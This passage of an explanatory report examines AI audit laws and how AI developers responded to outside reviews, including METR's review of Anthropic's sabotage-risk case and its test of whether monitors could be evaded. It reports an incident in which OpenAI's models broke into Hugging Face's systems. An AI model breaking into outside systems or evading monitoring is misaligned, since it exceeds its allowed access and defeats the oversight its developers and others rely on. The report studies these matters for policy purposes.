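| New York RAISE Act | A state office and a university centre | Possible penalties for violating the act, but no required audit report |
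| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A possible order to fix the problem, backed by fines |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No legal duty |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Whatever the company has agreed to |

California regulates AI auditors more closely than it does the companies they audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to report remedies for the deficiencies they find and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and they can't assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the preceding 12 months. The law bars unregistered auditors from offering these audits from January 2029, according to the official summary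 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

However, neither California law requires a developer to have an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law's scheme for state-approved auditors voluntary. The main incentive to take part is that if someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count the audit in the developer's favour. The audit could also hurt the developer if the report described a weakness that the developer then ignored, and that risk might be a better reason to fix the weakness than the recommendation itself.

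California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to bring forward much of this work, including criteria for approving auditors, which are now due by May 2027. He also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on more aggressive measures, including placing approved auditors inside AI companies and having them verify the companies' frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before it was finalized. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that, of the three states whose laws it compares, only Illinois requires an audit. New York is creating its own reviewers instead. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office will oversee the large developers, which must register by 1 January 2027. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced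 AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. These reviewers may find it easier to be critical than an auditor who wants to be hired again, because the companies neither choose them nor pay them directly.

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to fix the weaknesses an audit finds. Its AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

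Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a single repeat violation. These powers don't guarantee repairs, since American bank supervisors also had strong powers and were slow to use them on Silicon Valley Bank. The EU also doesn't provide a yearly audit report for every developer, so its regulators first have to decide to examine a developer.

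The US government has relied on voluntary measures. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam's guide for businesses, *United States*, groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards. A company that ignored its auditor would therefore break a public promise but not the law.

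Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make independent audits mandatory, but none has become law. A federal requirement could eventually replace Illinois's audit, because SB 315 lets a developer follow federal rules instead if the state agency decides they are at least substantially equivalent. To meet that standard, the federal rules must require independent audits. The voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify.

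In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every week could notice an unfinished repair much sooner than an auditor who comes once a year. But admitting evaluators doesn't commit a company to fixing what they find, and a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than it can escape a law.

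### A more demanding kind of audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that go well beyond what Illinois requires. Auditors would examine a company's whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A vague framework would protect a company less under this system, because auditors could criticise weak security even if the company had never promised anything better.

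The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading companies move to the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor would have to state the level in the report, whereas Illinois requires only a description of the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

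Auditors would recommend ways to fix the problems they found. The company could correct factual errors in the draft. Auditors would record its objections and how they dealt with them. If the company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. In Illinois the developer decides what to redact, and the Act doesn't require an auditor to confirm that the published summary is fair.

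Brundage and colleagues also want to replace the single yearly check with reviews that match how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and general security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as system settings. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depended on, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions no longer held.

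At the invented developer, a program could run every night to compare the list of former staff with the list of people who can access the weights. It would catch a forgotten account within a day rather than at the 2029 audit. It would also show whether closing the nine accounts had solved the problem or only removed that year's examples.

The proposal is less specific about follow-up. Its list of what a report should contain includes new recommendations but not the status of old ones. Adding their status would take little work, and without it a reader might not notice that the same weakness had appeared three years in a row.

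### Objections to the proposal

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily lead to more repairs. VA says it monitors its security continuously, yet its auditors carried over 17 recommendations in their latest report. If nobody has the time or authority to fix problems, automated checks could just add to the list of known ones. Such checks would probably help most with system findings, which organisations already fix more readily.

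Sending the full report to the board may not be enough, just as GAO's letters to department heads often aren't. A company's board may have more influence because it can usually replace the chief executive, but that helps only if its members understand the finding and care about it more than the next product launch.

Giving auditors more access also creates security risks. A thief could use a full report on unfixed weaknesses or an auditor's login. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, with legal penalties for leaks. Illinois allows similar precautions, but strict limits on auditors' notes could make it harder for another auditor to reproduce the work or check whether a fix was adequate.

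There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Many experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but letting other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

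The small number of leading AI companies makes auditor independence even harder. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get almost 17% from each. Even if payment doesn't depend on the results, an auditor may worry that a harsh report will lose the firm next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues accept this objection and call for research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

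They also acknowledge that companies may learn to satisfy the auditors without becoming safer. A developer could, for instance, name a senior employee head of weight security but give them no budget and no power to overrule anyone. To guard against weak audits, they propose an independent body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the PCAOB oversees accounting firms. This oversight would improve the audits but would not by itself oblige a developer to act on the findings.

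Continuous assurance is also difficult in practice because nobody has agreed how large a change to a model should invalidate an auditor's conclusion. If every small update did, companies would rarely have a valid assessment, but if only major releases did, a series of small changes could gradually make the assessment wrong.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if audits became more common. Their arguments could still be right, and they propose strict controls on auditors. But nobody has yet tried the full system on an AI developer, so they can only predict that audits would improve safety.

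## Have AI developers fixed what outside reviewers found?

AI developers have acted on many narrow requests from outside reviewers, sometimes within days. It is much harder to tell whether they have fixed broader weaknesses, because reviewers have rarely gone back to test them.

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so the evidence comes from reviews that companies agreed to, tests by government institutes, public report cards and the aftermath of one serious incident. Most of it concerns how companies test their models and argue that those models are safe, with much less on ordinary security weaknesses, such as former employees' accounts that still work.

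Many of the reviews come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested a model before release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's case that one of its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, and in May METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

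The table shows how the companies responded to these reviews and to two other outside bodies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in after the incident.

| Reviewer and date | Recommendation or weakness | Company's answer | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, mid-2025 | 17 recommendations on OpenAI's tests of an open model | OpenAI said it adopted 9 | METR read OpenAI's published paper and counted 8 |
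| METR, 2025, second request | Clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High" | OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not share them | METR still had concerns |
| CAISI, 2025 | Two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day | The claim is OpenAI's own |
| METR, February 2026 | Gaps in Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Anthropic revised its text in six days | METR reread it and dropped eight issues |
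| METR, May 2026 | Weak evidence that a model couldn't automate research | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version | METR reviewed the expected changes |
| METR and Redwood Research, August 2026 | Incomplete data for their investigation | OpenAI supplied more | Both used the new data |
| CrowdStrike, August 2026 | Changes to technology, policies and procedures | OpenAI announced new controls | METR's investigation did not cover the remedies |

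### OpenAI's 17 recommendations

The first case comes closest to showing what share of recommendations a developer adopted. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. METR reviewed the testing method, not the decision to release the model. OpenAI counted 53% of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted 47%.

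METR had marked six of the 17 recommendations as urgent. It classed five of those as implemented, but only three of the other 11. OpenAI evidently focused on the ones METR considered most important, and it gave reasons for those it rejected.

The rules also made a high implementation rate easier to reach. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out most programme findings. METR judged the results fairly generously, too. It had asked for graphs of how the model's results on biology and cyber tests changed as it used more computing power. OpenAI published them for only one test, but METR still counted the recommendation as implemented.

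The remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI explain what would make it rate a model's capability as "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". METR asked again after reading the published paper. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain why it chose them.

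OpenAI's policy openly allows such judgement, so the company did not break a promise. But outsiders can't check whether it applied its thresholds consistently or moved them when a model came close to them.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage report on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review on 25 February. METR received Anthropic's revised version on 3 March and then dropped two issues it had called significant and six minor ones. That left about six significant issues and nine minor ones.

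These were faults in an argument, which a company can fix by editing. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not stated clearly, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Several minor issues were claims made without reasons. A company can remove an issue of that kind by supplying the reason or by deleting the claim. Neither edit makes the model safer, though a clearer argument is easier to check.

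METR's other recommendations would require more than editing. Anthropic was automatically monitoring about 10% of its own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, for misbehaviour by the model, and METR advised it to monitor closer to 100%. The review records no response from Anthropic. METR also advised attacking the monitoring systems to see whether they could be evaded. Two weeks after the review came out, METR published the results of such an exercise at Anthropic, so the company at least allowed that test, though it may already have been planned.

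METR also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

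In May, METR criticised survey evidence in Anthropic's next report for some of the same reasons, including the small sample. That report was dated February, so Anthropic had little or no time to act on the earlier criticism, and this may not count as a repeat finding. VA's audit calendar caused the same problem over a longer period. METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the risk was very low, but in the second it added that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to establish this.

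### Government testers

The government institutes' tests are closer to a conventional security audit. In September 2025 OpenAI said that, besides the two vulnerabilities from CAISI, it had received more than a dozen reports from CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said it had responded with engineering fixes and changes to its filters, among other measures. One business day is a fast repair time by the standards of federal agencies, but these faults were in a single product.

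The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also includes something close to a retest, comparing two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of defeating the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They still succeeded with every system they tested. The weakness had become much harder to exploit but had not been removed, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

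### After the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its remedies on 26 August 2026, about five weeks after it discovered its models' part in the attack. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work. It had also kept its largest planned training run on hold, which significantly hindered its research.

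OpenAI had put only some of the remedies in place. It had built more controls to keep risky work off the internet, and it required automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It was still introducing stronger isolation for the programs that models run. Some research was slowly resuming, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

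OpenAI also admitted a programme weakness like those found at VA. One of its teams saw warning signs in late May, but the company did not respond properly until July. It therefore wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An outside auditor could test that rule quite easily by triggering an alert without warning and timing the response.

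Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of whether its changes work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits CrowdStrike with validating the company's key findings and helping to identify changes, which is different from testing those changes later. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated how the models had behaved. The agreed scope did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies or confirming the claims in its report.

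OpenAI responded to the investigators' complaints about evidence. The investigators had planned to spend two days at its offices. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back for two more days. They then noted that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set.

The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents of this kind and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. OpenAI's decision to let investigators in is consistent with that advice, but one investigation doesn't establish a regular practice.

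### The companies' say over what is published

These cases probably make developers look more responsive than they are, because companies had some control over which reviews were published. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its sabotage report, though METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future. The review of OpenAI's open model needed the company's approval, and OpenAI had one reference to an unpublished draft removed. METR says the changes did not affect its conclusions in either case.

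Other recommendations never became public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company its recommendations in a private report, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary. Any company could have left without METR disclosing that it had taken part. Because the recommendations are private, outsiders can't calculate how many of them the companies carried out.

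METR also depends on companies' goodwill. In the Hugging Face report, it said it had worried that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the problem. A government auditor with a legal right of access has less reason to worry about losing access.

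### Public report cards

Outside groups can rate companies publicly without their permission. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute hopes that comparing companies in public will put their reputations at stake and push them to improve. The table compares the 2026 grades with those from the previous edition, published in December 2025.

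| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved and four got worse. Some of these changes may be tiny. OpenAI lost its C+ by scoring 0.02 points below the 2.3 cutoff.

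The institute changed its method only slightly, keeping 35 indicators and adding two, on major safety incidents and military use. The new indicators could lower a company's grade even if its behavior stayed the same. Seven experts graded the companies and chose their own weights, so a change in the panel could also change the scores.

Progress is slightly greater over a longer period. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

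Outside reviewers have repeated their main criticisms. In December 2025, they faulted companies for lacking independent oversight, transparent threat modelling (an account of who might cause harm and how), measurable thresholds and clear triggers for protective measures (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Seven months later, they told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds quantitative or measurable, and criticised company frameworks for a lack of genuinely independent audits. METR had made a similar request about thresholds to OpenAI. There was some progress on threat modelling, where the reviewers credited Meta with publishing more detail.

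The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The Index is a poor guide to security, however. None of its 37 indicators is specifically about protecting model weights from theft. Companies can also gain credit without becoming safer, because one indicator is whether they answered the institute's survey and another is whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence the institute organised. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026, and five took part the previous winter (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

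SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' written safety frameworks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with only 35%, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in October 2024. The lower scores would be evidence that the companies had weakened their frameworks only if SaferAI had applied the same criteria both times. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Both sets of scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework.

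### Naming companies in public: the face-analysis audit

None of these ratings has a comparison group of companies that nobody rated. An older study of AI products had an imperfect one. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that classifies faces as male or female. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

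Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies the first audit had not named. The table shows the share of darker-skinned women each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
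| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and all three did better than the two unnamed ones. Outsiders retested the fault they had reported, and this case comes closer than any other in this section to showing that public findings lead to repairs.

This evidence still falls short of proof. The first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so we don't know whether they were also improving or had started out worse. The auditors did not choose the companies at random. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so their systems may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

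A broader assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology followed in December 2019, covering 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched two different people far more often when the faces were African American or Asian than when they were white. The results show that fixing the fault that *Gender Shades* reported had not removed similar faults across the industry. They don't show that the earlier repairs had failed, because matching faces is a different task from guessing gender.

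The audit also had advantages that a security auditor of AI developers won't have. Anyone could buy access to the products and repeat the test, and each company could see its error rate beside its competitors'. Without a company's permission, an outsider can't legally check whether a former employee still has access to its model weights.

### How AI developers differ from other audited organisations

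The best-supported difference is that the AI developers responded faster than VA. Anthropic revised its report in six days, and OpenAI acted on most of METR's urgent recommendations within weeks, while VA has left some findings open for years. The comparison is partly unfair, because the developers' quick responses mostly involved a document, a test or one product, and VA is also much quicker with system findings.

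Money should also help AI developers fix weaknesses, though this claim rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. OpenAI could afford to pause training and move staff to security, whereas VA blamed some of its delays on staff cuts. But a rich company can buy computing power for monitoring more easily than it can get several teams to agree on who must act on a warning.

AI systems also change faster than most government systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Publication dates give this claim some support. METR's review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research came out in May 2026, about three months after the report it assessed, and Anthropic released a much more capable model in June. Rapid change could help if each new model came with better safeguards, as in the British institute's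 comparison. It could also bring back old faults or make a repair irrelevant before anyone tested it.

The confidentiality of outside reviews is well documented. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. Government auditors also keep some findings secret, but GAO publishes totals that include its restricted recommendations, and no comparable count exists for AI developers. Confidentiality may slow repairs, but this is unproven. It could also speed them up, since a company may be franker with a reviewer who can't publish everything.

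Competition could discourage or encourage repairs. A developer that stops to fix a weakness may fall behind, and some companies have made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do. This is evidence that competition affects promises, but nobody has measured its effect on repairs. In the face-analysis audit, comparison with competitors may have encouraged companies to improve. OpenAI delayed its largest training run in 2026 while competitors kept working, but it did so because of a serious incident rather than a reviewer's recommendation.
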